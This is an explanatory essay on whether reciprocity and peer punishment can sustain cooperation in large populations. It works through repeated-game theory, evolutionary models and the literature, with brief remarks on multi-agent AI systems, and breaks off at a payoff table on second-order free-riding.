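# Whether direct reciprocity and in-group punishment can sustain large-scale cooperation, and what follows for multi-agent AI systems

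## The argument and the ideas it rests on

In biology and economics, cooperation is behaviour that benefits others, often requiring the individual to give something up. Humans cooperate with far more unrelated individuals than other mammals do. Much of this cooperation depends on people's ordinary dispositions to return favours, resent those who break shared rules, sometimes make sacrifices to punish them, and treat members of their own group better than outsiders. According to one influential argument, these dispositions work only among familiar partners and fail as populations grow, so large societies must rely on something else, usually said to be institutions. An institution is a set of rules that determines who may act and what happens when someone breaks the rules, together with the roles or records used to apply them. The argument is now also applied to AI, since developers build systems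 in which many AI agents interact, and some researchers propose institutions for those agents too.

In numbered form, the argument runs as follows.

1. Three dispositions stabilise behaviour in small communities: an aversion to breaking norms, a readiness to punish others who break them, and in-group bias, the habit of treating members of one's own group better than outsiders.
2. Each disposition depends on conditions that familiar settings supply. The same partners meet repeatedly, individuals can recognise one another, they hold the same norms, and they can see what others do.
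3. Large populations lack those conditions.
4. Therefore, where large populations cooperate, something other than these dispositions sustains the cooperation.

Peer punishment, in-group bias and direct reciprocity depend on different conditions. Peer punishment, in which a participant accepts a loss to impose one on someone who broke a norm, requires a visible breach but no repeated contact, so a bystander can punish a stranger they will never see again. (It also invites second-order free-riding, in which participants cooperate but leave the punishing to others.) In-group bias requires a recognisable marker of group membership, such as an accent or a uniform, but no knowledge of the individual. Direct reciprocity, or returning a favour, is more demanding because it requires meeting the same partner again and remembering what happened. A large population could lose some of these conditions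 and keep others.

### Dilemmas, repetition and coordination

A social dilemma is a situation in which each participant gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. The donation game is about the simplest example. Two players each choose whether to give up 1 point so that the other receives 3. If both give, each ends up with 2 points, and if neither gives, each ends up with 0. If only one gives, that player loses 1 point and the other gains 3. A player therefore always does 1 point better by refusing, getting 3 instead of 2 if the other gives and 0 instead of −1 if the other refuses. But if both refuse for this reason, each gets 0 instead of 2.

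Helping can pay when the same players meet repeatedly. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed in 1971 that selection could favour what is now called direct reciprocity, in which individuals help or refuse a partner according to how that partner treated them before. Suppose that after every meeting two players have a probability w of meeting again, and that one of them helps until the partner refuses, then never helps that partner again. Against this player, someone who always helps earns 2 per meeting over an average of 1/(1 − w) meetings, while someone who always refuses earns 3 once and nothing afterwards. Helping therefore pays when 2/(1 − w) is greater than 3, or when w exceeds 1/3. With a cost c and a benefit b in place of 1 and 3, the condition becomes w > c/b. At w = 1/2, always helping earns 4 and always refusing earns 3. At w = 1/5, always helping earns only 2.5, so refusing is the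 better choice.

This condition does not include group size. A larger group can therefore affect direct reciprocity between two players only by making them less likely to meet again, or by making it harder for them to know whom they have met and what happened.

In a coordination problem, by contrast, participants want to match or fit their actions together, and nobody gains by deviating alone once they do. The standard example is drivers keeping to the same side of the road. Another is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers the stag if the other turns up, so a pair who already hunt stags need no threat to keep doing so. Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, observe that cooperation of this kind may not need punishment to stabilise it. Yet they also describe morality as the solution to a "social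 coordination problem" while crediting it with reducing free-riding, which is a dilemma. This literature often conflates the two, which matters for questions of scale. A convention can spread through millions of people because no one has a reason to break it, so its spread is no evidence that those people would cooperate when they could gain by defecting.

The two are linked, which may explain the confusion. If players in the donation game at w = 1/2 choose between the reciprocating rule above and constant refusal, two reciprocators earn 4 each and two refusers earn 0. When a reciprocator meets a refuser, the first loses 1 and the second gains 3. Reciprocating is now the best reply to a reciprocator, though refusing is still the best reply to a refuser. Repetition has turned the dilemma into a coordination problem with one good and one bad stable outcome. A proof that reciprocity can sustain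 cooperation therefore does not show how a population of refusers would come to cooperate.

### Group size and population size

"Size" can refer to two different quantities. Group size, n, is the number of participants in one game or public good. Population size, N, is the number of individuals from whom partners or groups are drawn. In a city of a million people who trade in pairs, n = 2 and N = 1,000,000. Even *When is bigger better* (Powers and Lehmann, 2016), a careful review of how group size affects the evolution of helping, uses the same letter for the number of partners an individual has to remember and the number of participants in one shared project.

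A larger n makes cooperation harder to sustain through the game itself. Suppose each member of a group chooses whether to pay 1 into a project that yields 3, which the group splits equally. A contributor gets back 0.75 of each unit paid in a group of four, but only 0.10 in a group of thirty. Reciprocity also suffers, because a member can withhold help from one defector only by withholding it from everybody. Powers and Lehmann summarise a result that Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson published in 1988 on rules of the form "help if enough others helped last time". When groups form at random, the only stable version is to help if all the others helped, and that rule can spread only if some group happens to consist entirely of its followers. If one individual in ten follows the rule, a follower in a pair has a one in ten chance of a partner who also follows it, while in a group of ten the chance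 that the other nine all follow it is one in a billion.

Takezawa argues in *Revisiting 'The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups'* that the conclusion is premature, because the results change significantly if players adjust their contributions by degrees to the group's average instead of contributing all or nothing. Larger groups are also not always at a disadvantage, because some goods need a threshold number of contributors. Bark beetles, for example, must attack a conifer in large numbers to overcome its resin. Powers and Lehmann conclude that for many collective tasks the gain from helping is greatest at intermediate group sizes.

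A larger N leaves the two-player game unchanged but lowers the re-encounter rate, which is how often the same two individuals meet again. Suppose everyone plays the donation game in rounds, with a new random partner each time, and that after each round there is a 99% chance of another. The chance that a given pair will meet again is about 0.91 in a population of 11, 0.50 in a population of 101, and 0.09 in a population of 1,001. It drops below the threshold of 1/3 at a population of just under 200. In this example, the chance falls with population size only because partners are drawn at random from everyone. If each member of a population of a million deals only with the same ten neighbours, the chance stays at 0.91, and reciprocity is as safe as in the population of 11.

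Memory also sets a limit. In an experiment that Powers and Lehmann cite, people who had to recall whether each of 15 group members had cooperated in their last action were wrong 24% of the time, roughly as if they had remembered half the answers and guessed the rest. They lacked monitoring, the general term for any information that participants or an authority receive about who did what. A ledger can provide this information when people can't remember it.

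### Who holds the view

The evolutionary form of the argument owes most to Boyd and Richerson, who study cultural change with mathematical tools from population biology. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, call their account the tribal social instincts hypothesis. In this account, groups differ in their customs, and the differences survive migration between groups because people tend to copy the majority and punish deviants. Groups with more cooperative customs then defeat or absorb the others. In Highland New Guinea, for instance, defeated clans fairly often dissolved while most of their members survived and joined other groups, which can favour some customs over others but hardly changes the mix of genes. Over a long period, life under such customs favoured people with a capacity for shame, an attachment to symbolically marked groups and a willingness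 to punish rule-breakers. These are close to the three dispositions in the argument.

In the hypothesis, "familiar" has a broad meaning. *An evolutionary theory of commons management* describes a psychology adapted to societies of a few hundred to a few thousand people, too many for everyone to know everyone else. Larger societies came later. According to Richerson and Boyd (2001), in *Institutional Evolution in the Holocene*, a steadier climate made farming possible about 11,500 years ago, and competition between societies then favoured those with more elaborate institutions.

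Richerson and colleagues call these institutions "work-arounds" because they use old instincts on a new scale. Armies dress recruits alike and divide them into small units that eat together. A chain of command lets each leader deal mainly with a few near-equals one level down, and newspapers let strangers think of themselves as one people. But loyalty to the small unit often subverts the aims of the whole, and complex societies still need police. The historical evidence is suggestive at best, since almost any large organisation contains small groups, and Richerson and colleagues make only "limited claims" for the hypothesis.

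Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, reaches a related conclusion from the study of moral emotions. In *Deep Pragmatism*, he separates two problems. The first is the tragedy of the commons, in which each member of a group gains by taking more of a shared resource than the group can sustain. Basic morality solves this problem with the help of intuitions such as the impulse to punish comrades who do not contribute their share, an example from Science News' *Moral Tribes*, a review of Greene's book of that name. Basic morality does not solve the second problem, the "tragedy of common sense morality", in which groups have conflicting senses of right and wrong. Nagel, in *Joshua Greene’s Moral Tribes Reviewed by Thomas Nagel*, quotes Greene's statement that moral brains "evolved for cooperation within groups", and perhaps only within personal relationships. The remedy, according to the summary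 that accompanies Carnegie Council's *Moral Tribes* (2013), is to trust fast intuition within small groups and slow reasoning between larger ones.

Greene's problem, however, comes from boundaries between groups with different norms. It arises between two villages of fifty people whose norms clash, but not within a nation of millions that shares a single set of norms. The argument from moral emotions therefore supports the premise about shared norms but has little bearing on repeated meetings or visible conduct. The problem is also partly a coordination failure, since each side may be willing to cooperate on its own terms. Greene's remedy is a different way of thinking, whereas Boyd and Richerson look to institutions.

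### Who disputes it

The philosophers Buchanan and Powell object less to the evolutionary account than to the conclusions others draw from it. As they lay it out, the account holds that cooperation among many non-relatives needs punishment. Punishing leaves the punisher worse off, so it could evolve only through selection between groups, and such selection is strong enough only where lethal conflict between groups is frequent. Buchanan and Powell accept on balance that conflict shaped human morality, though they find the physical evidence equivocal. They know of no cave painting of warring bands and no skeleton with an embedded spear point from the period when morality probably emerged. They also report dissent from the anthropologist Raymond Kelly, who dates war proper to the rise of farming, and the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who thinks that cooperation made war possible rather than growing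 out of it.

Buchanan and Powell deny that evolution "hard-wired" people for exclusive moralities. Cultures vary more in their hostility to outsiders than in their favouritism towards insiders, which suggests that one can exist without the other. They infer that people have a flexible moral capacity that can develop towards exclusion or inclusion, depending on their surroundings. Their main evidence is what they call the "inclusivist anomaly". Large numbers of people now support human rights for everyone, legal protection for animals, and costly help for those who can neither repay nor threaten them. Selection for success in competition between groups would not be expected to produce this morality. It also cannot be an automatic by-product of older capacities, because people had those capacities for tens of thousands of years before it became widespread.

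This is a good objection to the idea that in-group bias sets a fixed limit on cooperation. It is a much weaker objection to the idea that large populations need institutions, because Buchanan and Powell themselves credit institutions and cultural practices with getting people to treat strangers well even when they feel little for them.

Other critics reject the picture of small warring bands altogether. Some evidence for their view comes from Richerson and Boyd, who defend that picture but describe trade fairs and regional cults in native California that brought together thousands of people, often from different language groups. In *How small-scale societies achieve large-scale cooperation*, Glowacki and Lew-Levy (2022) argue that societies without centralised institutions often cooperate on a large scale, through means including social norms, reciprocal exchange and reputation.

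The argument about scale could hold even if the war story is wrong, because whether returning a favour benefits someone depends on the chance of meeting again, wherever the inclination to return it came from. Evidence of large-scale cooperation without central institutions is a bigger problem for the argument because it bears directly on the conclusion.

### How strong a claim

Much of the disagreement comes from treating claims of different strength as if they were the same. The strongest claim is that dispositions to reciprocate and to punish within the group do nothing to sustain cooperation in a large population, whatever else is in place. If Richerson and colleagues are right about work-arounds, this is false, because armies and nations depend on the loyalties and resentments that these dispositions involve.

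A more moderate claim is that the dispositions contribute to cooperation in large populations but cannot sustain it without institutions. Richerson and colleagues hold this view, and so do Powers and Lehmann, who conclude that reciprocity alone cannot sustain cooperation in very large groups. The strength of this claim depends on what counts as an institution. Richerson and Boyd include any customary rules that create structures serving collective functions. By that standard, every foraging society known to ethnographers has institutions, and the claim comes close to being true by definition. If an institution must have roles or records for applying its rules, some of the societies that Glowacki and Lew-Levy describe may be counterexamples. The people who cooperate can also create institutions themselves. Powers, van Schaik and Lehmann (2021), in *Cooperation in large‐scale human societies*,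 argue that self-interested people kept cooperating as societies grew because they devised new rules for their own exchanges and shared projects.

The most cautious claim is that the dispositions scale under stated conditions, such as a high re-encounter rate or reliable monitoring. Group size is then an obstacle only if growth undermines those conditions, and the dispute is about whether it does. One example is indirect reciprocity, which means helping or refusing someone according to their reputation for how they treated others. Powers and Lehmann credit the economist Michihiro Kandori with showing in 1992 that cooperation can hold in groups of any size if the rate of error about reputations stays constant. They accept the mathematics but reject the assumption of a constant error rate, because members of a larger group can observe a smaller share of what happens and must rely on gossip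 that has passed through more people. Their objection seems right for people who depend on memory and talk, but less obviously right for any population, human or artificial, with access to a common record.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of the question. A theorem can establish that cooperation is stable under exact assumptions, but not that a real population meets them. Simulations can show how cooperation spreads or collapses, but only among the strategies the modeller allowed. Studies of people show actual behaviour, but laboratory groups are usually small, and outside the laboratory many causes act at once. Experiments with AI agents can vary n, N and monitoring separately and at low cost, but their results apply only to the models and instructions tested. Extending them to other models, let alone to people, requires further evidence.

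## What the theory of repeated games says about size

Repeated-game theory is the study of which patterns of behaviour can sustain themselves when the same players face the same kind of choice many times. Its basic concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Its best-known results, the folk theorems, show roughly that if players care enough about the future and learn enough about what the others did, almost any outcome that everyone prefers to mutual defection can be an equilibrium. This holds for any number of players, so the theory, taken literally, sets no limit on the size of a cooperating group.

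How patient players must be matters a great deal, because folk theorems usually fix the number of players and let patience grow, whereas to study scale we need to fix patience and let the number of players grow. Even when a cooperative equilibrium exists, it may be of little use because it collapses at the first mistake or cannot get started among defectors. Two worked examples show how large these differences can be.

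### Random partners

This example uses the donation game again, with a cost c of 1 and a benefit b of 3. In each round, every player meets one of the other N − 1 players at random, and another round follows with probability d. (Economists call d the discount factor and also use it to represent impatience.) Players remember every past meeting. If a partner refuses to help them, they refuse to help that partner at every later meeting but keep helping everyone else.

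A player who refuses today saves c, and then forfeits b − c, the net gain from mutual help, each time the two meet again. The expected number of further rounds is d/(1 − d), and a given partner turns up in one round out of N − 1. The threat therefore deters a refusal only if

(b − c) × d/((1 − d)(N − 1)) ≥ c.

With d at 0.95, players can expect 19 more rounds, and the condition becomes 38/(N − 1) ≥ 1, so reciprocity holds up to N = 39. In a population of 40, cheating pays even if nobody's memory fails. The limit rises only in proportion to the expected number of remaining rounds, so a population of a million would need about 500,000 more rounds. A larger benefit has a similarly modest effect. If b were 11, the limit would be 191.

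Size undermines cooperation when individuals in larger groups interact less often with each partner. Murase, Hilbe and Baek (2022), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations*, remove this effect by starting with populations in which every individual plays an endlessly repeated donation game with every other. When the benefit of helping is high, large populations end up more cooperative than small ones. In a small population, strategies that aim to outdo each co-player do well, because hurting one co-player hurts a sizeable share of the competition. Splitting a population into separate groups therefore promotes cooperation when the benefit is small and hinders it when the benefit is large. Few people could keep up an endless game with each of a million others, but the result shows that a large population does not in itself hinder cooperation.

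Kandori's 1992 work on what economists call community enforcement shows another way past the limit, in which people punish on one another's behalf. In one version players know nothing about their partners. Anyone who meets a refusal refuses everybody from then on, so the number of refusers roughly doubles each round until refusals reach the original cheat. Because of the doubling, a thousandfold increase in population delays the punishment by only about ten rounds. With the payoffs above and d = 0.95, a rough calculation that ignores chance variation in the spread has cheating lose at N = 1,000 and still lose, though narrowly, at a million. (A player who has just met a refusal must also prefer passing it on to containing it, which depends on the payoffs.)

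This scheme is fragile because an accidental refusal has the same effect as a deliberate one. If players refuse by mistake 1% of the time, a population of 1,000 produces about ten accidental refusals in the first round, and each starts a spread of further refusals that nothing stops.

Kandori's other version gives each player a label that records whether they have kept to the rule, and partners help or refuse accordingly. This works at any N if the labels stay accurate, but Powers and Lehmann reject that assumption for people who rely on gossip. They cite a simple model in which discriminating helpers can resist defectors only if the chance of knowing a partner's record exceeds c/b, here 1/3. If ten random members of the population see each act of help and nobody passes the news on, that chance is about 10/N, which falls below 1/3 once N exceeds 30. Powers and Lehmann accept that gossip can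 do better for a while, since several reports about the same person let listeners discount a false one. A shared record would avoid the problem, but a rule with a shared record is already close to an institution, so this half of Kandori's result does little to support the idea that dispositions alone are enough.

### One shared project

Suppose the shared project, in which each of n members can pay in 1 to yield 3 for the group, is now repeated, and each member pays only if everybody paid in the previous round. A member who holds back keeps 1 but loses a 3/n share of the return, for a gain of 1 − 3/n. Cooperation then ends for good, so the member forgoes 2 in every later round, a loss worth 2d/(1 − d). Because the gain never exceeds 1 for any n, the threat works in a group of any size as long as 2d/(1 − d) ≥ 1, which requires d to be at least 1/3. In *Repeated Games with Many Players*, Sugaya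 and Wolitzky (2026) use a similar game to show that one bit of information per round, enough to tell whether anybody defected, can sustain cooperation in an arbitrarily large group.

This changes when members make mistakes. Suppose each intended contribution fails one time in a hundred. The chance that all the other members contribute in a given round is then about 91% in a group of 10, 37% in a group of 100 and one in 23,000 in a group of 1,000. In a group of 100, the first lapse would end cooperation within two rounds on average.

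Mistakes also weaken the incentive to contribute. A member's contribution keeps cooperation going only if everyone else's goes through, and even then cooperation will probably not last. With d at 0.95, the rule is an equilibrium up to n = 106, and unlimited patience would raise that limit only to 111. At n = 100, the rule is therefore still an equilibrium, but it yields only a round or two of cooperation.

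The natural fix is to let the group start again. Under a rule called win-stay lose-shift, or all-or-none, members contribute whenever everyone did the same thing in the previous round, whether or not that was contributing. After a lapse, nobody contributes for one round, and then cooperation resumes. If the project multiplies contributions by r, this rule is an equilibrium in a group of n members when r is at least 2n/(n + 1). That threshold is always below 2, so a multiplier of 3 is enough for any group size. But restarting also requires unanimity. If members who intend to contribute fail to 1% of the time, and those who intend not to contribute do so 1% of the time, a group following the rule will intend to cooperate in about 90% of rounds with 10 members, 37% with 100, and almost none with 1,000.

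The other possible fix is to overlook a few lapses, but this encourages free-riding. If the rule tolerates one member who doesn't contribute, every member would like to be that one. This is why only the strictest rule was stable in Boyd and Richerson's 1988 model.

### Diluted responses

Powers and Lehmann trace the effect of group size to responsiveness, their term for how much others adjust their help when one individual changes theirs. If helping has no other reward, an individual gains from it only if the benefit to others, multiplied by responsiveness, exceeds what the helper gives up. Two partners who remember each other's last move can have a responsiveness close to 1. In a shared project with n members, responsiveness falls to the order of 1/n even with perfect memory, because members react to the group's total and each contribution is a small part of it. It falls equally fast in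 generalised reciprocity, in which people who have received help pass it on to whoever comes next. Help must then pass through many people before it returns to the original helper, and any of them may fail to pass it on.

The 1/n figure applies to rules that respond in proportion to what the group did. It doesn't apply to the all-or-nothing rule, because when nobody makes mistakes, a single defection changes everybody's behaviour. That sensitivity also makes the rule fragile when players do make mistakes.

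For pairs, Powers and Lehmann's argument rests on the limits of memory, where the evidence is harder to interpret. *Reciprocity*, a review of behavioural research, compares the error rates of over 20% found in memory experiments with models by Bowles and Gintis in which errors of only 2% make reciprocity unlikely to evolve in groups of four. Taken at face value, these figures would rule out reciprocity in the bands of more than 30 people in which early humans lived. The review concludes that people either can remember more than the experiments suggest or reciprocate in ways that require less memory. Partners in the laboratory are also strangers about whom there is little to remember, which probably makes them harder to keep track of than neighbours.

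*Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* (Hilbe, Wu and colleagues, 2015) simulated how dilution affects a population whose strategies evolve. Its 100 individuals formed random groups to play a repeated shared-project game with a multiplier of 2, and tended to copy whoever earned more. They could always contribute, never contribute, or use proportional tit-for-tat, which contributes with a probability equal to the share of the others who contributed last time. They could also use an "extortionate" variant, which contributed somewhat less readily and so never earned less than the group average, or a "generous" variant, which always contributed after full cooperation and forgave some lapses.

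In groups of four, proportional and extortionate players reduced the number of defectors, and generous players then took over. Cooperation was not permanent, because unconditional cooperators could drift in among the generous players and allow defectors to spread again. In groups of eight, only defectors and extortionate players spread. The larger group size prevented the move to generosity but not the first step, since proportional and extortionate players can drift into a population of defectors at no disadvantage in a group of any size.

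The turning point depends on the generous strategy's slope s, which lies between 0 and 1. If a player using the strategy ends up 1 point below the payoff from full cooperation, the others end up s points below it on average. A smaller s means more forgiveness. In a group of n players, a lone defector gains when 1 − 1/(n − 1) exceeds s. With the slope of 0.8 used in the simulations, that happens in groups of more than six. Preventing it in a group of 100 requires an s of at least about 0.99, which leaves almost no room for forgiveness. But a strategy needs forgiveness to survive mistakes, so a large group cannot easily protect itself against both defectors and mistakes.

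In a further simulation, one player kept a fixed strategy while the rest of the group adapted. A fixed player who reciprocated made small groups more cooperative. In groups of eight, the others behaved much the same whatever the fixed player's strategy, except that they took advantage of one who always cooperated.

The groups this work calls "large" are still small, because computing time for unrestricted strategies grows exponentially with group size, which makes groups of more than five to ten players impractical to compute. When Hilbe and colleagues allowed every strategy that depends only on the previous round, average payoffs still fell as groups grew. Win-stay lose-shift remained more common than chance would predict, but the share of time the population spent near it fell from over 20% in groups of fewer than five to 12% in groups of seven.

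The simulations also held the multiplier fixed as n rose, so a contributor's own return on each unit fell from 0.5 in a group of four to 0.25 in a group of eight. Some of the apparent effect of size is therefore due to lower returns. Hilbe and colleagues acknowledge this and note that in *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas* (Pinheiro, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2014), win-stay lose-shift stayed successful when the multiplier grew in step with group size. They doubt that many real projects, such as managing a common resource, become so much more productive as groups grow. For large groups, they suggest alliances, central institutions and additional interactions between pairs. *Think global, act local* (Hauser, Hendriks and colleagues, 2016) provides some experimental support for the last of these, since participants refused to help neighbours who gave little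 to a project shared by about 39 people.

### Getting started among defectors

The first reciprocators in a population of defectors put themselves at a disadvantage by helping in the opening round, and get nothing back unless enough others in their group also help. Relatedness can place them in the same group, because the descendants of one reciprocator tend to live near each other. Boyd and Richerson concluded in 1988 that the advantage from relatedness fades quickly as groups grow.

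That conclusion depended on a model of relatedness in which each other member of a reciprocator's group shares the trait with a fixed probability, independently of the rest. Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente (2014), in *Hunter–Gatherer population structure and the evolution of contingent cooperation*, object that common descent produces clusters. If one member of the group has inherited the trait from a shared ancestor, others are more likely to have inherited it too. In a group of 40 with a relatedness of 0.07, a rare cooperator whose strategy continues only if at least ten members cooperate finds the nine companions it needs about 0.12% of the time if members share the trait independently. With clustering, the figure is about 5.5%.

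*A simple rule for the evolution of contingent cooperation in large groups* (Schonmann and Boyd, 2016) gives a condition for contingent cooperation to spread when it is rare. Let R be relatedness, and let θ be the share of the group that must cooperate for a cooperator to continue. The chance that a rare cooperator's group reaches this threshold is about (1 − θ) raised to the power 1/R − 1. If the group falls short, the cooperator wastes one round of help, but if it reaches the threshold, the cooperator benefits in every round the group plays together. If the loss and the gain per round are of similar size, the strategy can spread when the number of rounds exceeds the odds against reaching the threshold.

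At a relatedness of 0.07, a threshold of 20% requires 18 rounds, 25% requires 45, 40% requires 887, and 50% requires about 10,000. The number of rounds also rises sharply as relatedness falls. At a relatedness of 0.02, even a threshold of 10% requires more than 170 rounds.

Group size does not appear in this formula. Schonmann and Boyd derive it for very large groups and express the threshold as a share, so reciprocity has the same prospects in a group of 10,000 as in a group of 1,000. This result seriously corrects the view, which Boyd himself had earlier supported, that reciprocity cannot get started in large groups. The obstacle is how strict the reciprocators are.

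But lenient strategies tolerate defectors, so defectors stay, and the population settles into a mixture in which most individuals contribute nothing. Schonmann and Boyd compare this to public radio in the United States, which a small fraction of listeners pay for. They think near-universal cooperation is more likely to come from punishment, because a few punishers can get many others to contribute.

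The formula also assumes that a group that does well can grow or send out more migrants. If crowding at home cancels the gain, no number of rounds is enough. The relatedness of 0.07 is the higher of two genetic estimates for foraging peoples that Boyd and colleagues cite; the other is about 0.01. They find that at the lower figure, lenient cooperation can spread only in quite small groups with very large long-run payoffs. In a group of ten with a threshold of three, for example, a cooperator needs two companions and at least a hundred or so rounds, which is plausible for sharing food but much less so for going to war.

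### How much information a large group needs

The folk theorems require players to learn "enough" about one another, and Sugaya and Wolitzky measure how much that is. In their model, chance can turn each player's action into a different outcome, independently of the other players. Players then see a signal that depends on all the outcomes. The signal's channel capacity, C, is a standard information-theory measure of how much it can reveal, at most, about who did what. A signal with two possible values has a capacity of at most one bit per round, however many players it covers.

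Their main theorem limits how much self-restraint an equilibrium can sustain. Self-restraint here means what players could gain in the current round by acting selfishly, averaged over all n players in the game. In any equilibrium it is at most a constant times

√(d/(1 − d) × C/n).

The constant depends on how noisy the outcomes are and how widely payoffs can vary. When C/n, the capacity per player, is much smaller than 1 − d, the bound is close to zero and players behave almost as they would in a single encounter. Information about separate players adds up, so if the signal can reveal only a limited total, the average player's share shrinks as the group grows. The signal then reveals too little about what the average player did for others to reward or punish it.

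The effect of size then depends largely on what people observe. If everyone sees only an aggregate, such as a market price or the state of a fishery, C stays roughly fixed, so the expected number of future rounds has to grow at least in proportion to n. If each person generates a separate signal, as in the rating systems of online marketplaces, C grows with n and size is no obstacle. Random pairing also falls in this second category, since every player sees what one partner did.

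This is consistent with the limit of 39 in the first worked example. That limit arose because each piece of information stayed with a single partner, even though the population as a whole had plenty. Sugaya and Wolitzky distinguish societies that have too little information from those that have enough but scattered among their members. Kandori's schemes address only the second problem.

The theorem has a near converse. Suppose that in each round a random audit publicly reveals each player's outcome with the same small probability. Cooperation is then possible if (1 − d) × n × log n/C is small enough. This differs from the failure condition only by the factor log n, which merely doubles when n rises from a thousand to a million. Occasional checks on individuals are therefore nearly the best use of a given amount of information.

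The bound still applies if only a mediator sees the signal and privately tells each player what to do. Appointing a coordinator who sees the same aggregate as everyone else therefore gains nothing. This makes the usual claim that large groups need institutions more specific. To help, an institution has to find out more about individuals, make people expect to interact for longer, or widen the range of payoffs, for instance with harsher penalties.

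Sugaya and Wolitzky's third result concerns collective punishment, where everyone's prospects rise and fall together, as in a price war or the second worked example. The expected future then has to grow exponentially with the size of the group, which in practice rules out cooperation.

Suppose each payment has a 1% chance of failing by accident, and the whole group is punished if too many fail. A group of 100 that tolerates three failures will be punished by accident in 1.8% of rounds, and one deliberate defector raises the chance of punishment to 7.8%. A group of 10,000 must tolerate about 120 failures to keep accidental punishments near 2% of rounds. One defector then raises the chance only from 2.2% to 2.8%, so the threat of punishment does little to deter cheating. Tolerating more failures would reduce accidental punishments, but it would also reduce the effect of a single defector.

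Large groups that do cooperate usually aim their sanctions more narrowly, at the members who break the rules. Sugaya and Wolitzky's example is a government-sanctioned cartel of more than 7,000 maple syrup producers in Quebec, which monitors each member's sales and can impound violators' syrup. Its members do not seem to fear that one producer's cheating will bring down the whole cartel. The case fits the theory well, but government backing makes it quite different from cooperation sustained by dispositions.

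### Bad apples and targeted penalties

Any large population is likely to contain a few "bad apples", people who never cooperate. *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2022) shows that their effect on everyone else depends on whether defecting is "population dominant", meaning that someone who defects always earns more than the population average, by a margin proportional to the share of people doing something else. If it is, and each person has some small independent chance of being a bad apple, cooperation disappears as the population grows, even if everyone can see exactly what everyone else does.

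The proof compares what sensible people earn in equilibrium with what one of them would earn by copying the bad apples. Suppose a population of 1,000 contains 50 bad apples, give or take about seven. If one sensible person copies them, there appear to be 51. That number was almost as likely as 50, so everyone else reacts much as before, and the imitator earns nearly as much as a real bad apple. In equilibrium, imitation cannot earn more than sensible people already get, yet bad apples earn more than average by assumption. Both can be true only if the two groups earn almost the same, which requires sensible people to defect nearly all the time too.

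Cooperation can survive if there is a way to push defectors' payoffs below the average. When people interact in pairs and know each other's identity, they can refuse to help a known defector while still helping one another, which makes cooperation possible if everyone can see what everyone does. Shunning no longer deters defection if each act of help also benefits the whole population by a large enough amount, because the shunned defector still receives that benefit.

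Voluntary rewards fail to sustain cooperation in a large population, however precisely they target contributors. Fines can succeed if defectors cannot decline them. To see why rewards fail, suppose members of a public project can send money to contributors, with one cent of every dollar lost on the way. The money comes from other members, so transfers cannot raise the population's average payoff, and someone who neither works nor pays still does better than that average.

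Penalties therefore have to fall only on defectors, for reasons of both information and imitation. On this point, the theory supports direct reciprocity more than the argument about scale suggests. Refusing to help a partner who has defected penalizes that partner without harming anyone else. In a large population, this penalty fails when the two are unlikely to meet again or when nobody can exclude the defector from the good at stake. Fines pose a separate difficulty because somebody has to collect them.

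### Institutions as equilibria

Lehmann, Powers and van Schaik (2022), in *Four levers of reciprocity across human societies*, are much more optimistic. They conclude from the folk theorems that the "reciprocity principle" can support cooperation in a society of any size. They define the principle as cooperation that people sustain because their present conduct affects how others treat them later. This covers a forager who shares meat, a villager who fears ridicule and a taxpayer who fears prison. Repetition also creates many equilibria, so people still have to coordinate on a good one. Strangers who tried to build an irrigation system with no means of communicating would probably end up near the worst equilibrium.

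Powers and Lehmann, who also co-wrote the 2022 paper, concluded in 2016 that reciprocity alone cannot sustain cooperation in very large groups. The two positions are compatible because they define "reciprocity" differently. In 2016 it meant individuals responding to what they remembered or had heard about one another, and by 2022 it also included courts, taxes and police. The fact that reciprocity in the broader sense extends to large societies is therefore no evidence that it does so in the narrower sense.

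Lehmann and colleagues support their claim with a survey of five types of society, from mobile foragers to liberal democracies. They argue that as societies become more complex, they rely more on nested groups, local enforcement with local information, central enforcement with coercive power, and formal rules. These features fit the mathematics well. Nesting keeps the group each person deals with small, and six levels, with ten members or subgroups per group, are enough to organise a million people. Money lets people trade without tracking who did what for whom. But the survey is a conceptual reading of history that checks whether known societies are consistent with the theory, which is an easy test to pass because the theory allows almost any outcome.

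Lehmann and colleagues' statement that cooperation is feasible "regardless of societal scale" is true in the sense of the folk theorems, and they list sufficient information and sufficient concern for the future among their conditions. But Sugaya and Wolitzky's bound shows that if patience stays fixed while a society grows, cooperation requires information about individuals to grow in step. Societies have to work to produce this information, and that is much of what tax offices, courts and land registries do.

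The claim is more persuasive as an account of what institutions are. Judges, police officers and clerks apply the law, and they too could gain by shirking or taking bribes. Lehmann and colleagues note that handing power to a leader solves coordination problems but creates new dilemmas, because leaders may serve themselves. If officials do their jobs because they expect to lose pay, position or reputation otherwise, the institution is itself an equilibrium of a larger repeated game that includes them as players.

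This affects the last step of the argument about scale, which holds that something other than people's dispositions sustains cooperation in large populations. On the equilibrium view, part of what sustains it is the same conditional behaviour, now among officials who work together regularly and keep records on everybody else. This view is compatible with the moderate claim that dispositions need institutions to work at scale, but it contradicts the idea that institutions are a separate force that takes over where reciprocity stops.

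## Evolutionary models of punishment

Reciprocity is weak in groups because withholding help from a defector also hurts everyone who contributed. Punishment seems to avoid this problem, since a fine falls only on the defector and the rest of the group can carry on cooperating. *When Punishment Pays* (Roberts, 2013) gives this as the reason to consider punishment in groups of more than two. But somebody has to impose the fines. Evolutionary models assume that a strategy spreads, through inheritance or imitation, when its followers do better than others, and they track whether a readiness to punish becomes common.

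### Second-order free-riding

In the shared project, each contribution of 1 again produces a total return of 3, and the group has ten members. Punishers contribute and fine every defector 0.5, paying 0.2 per fine. The table gives what each type earns in one round.

| Members of the group | Defector | Cooperator who does not punish | Punisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 defectors, 4 cooperators, 4 punishers | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
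| 2 defectors, 7 cooperators, 1 punisher | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| No defectors, 5 cooperators, 5 punishers | – | 2.0 | 2.0 |

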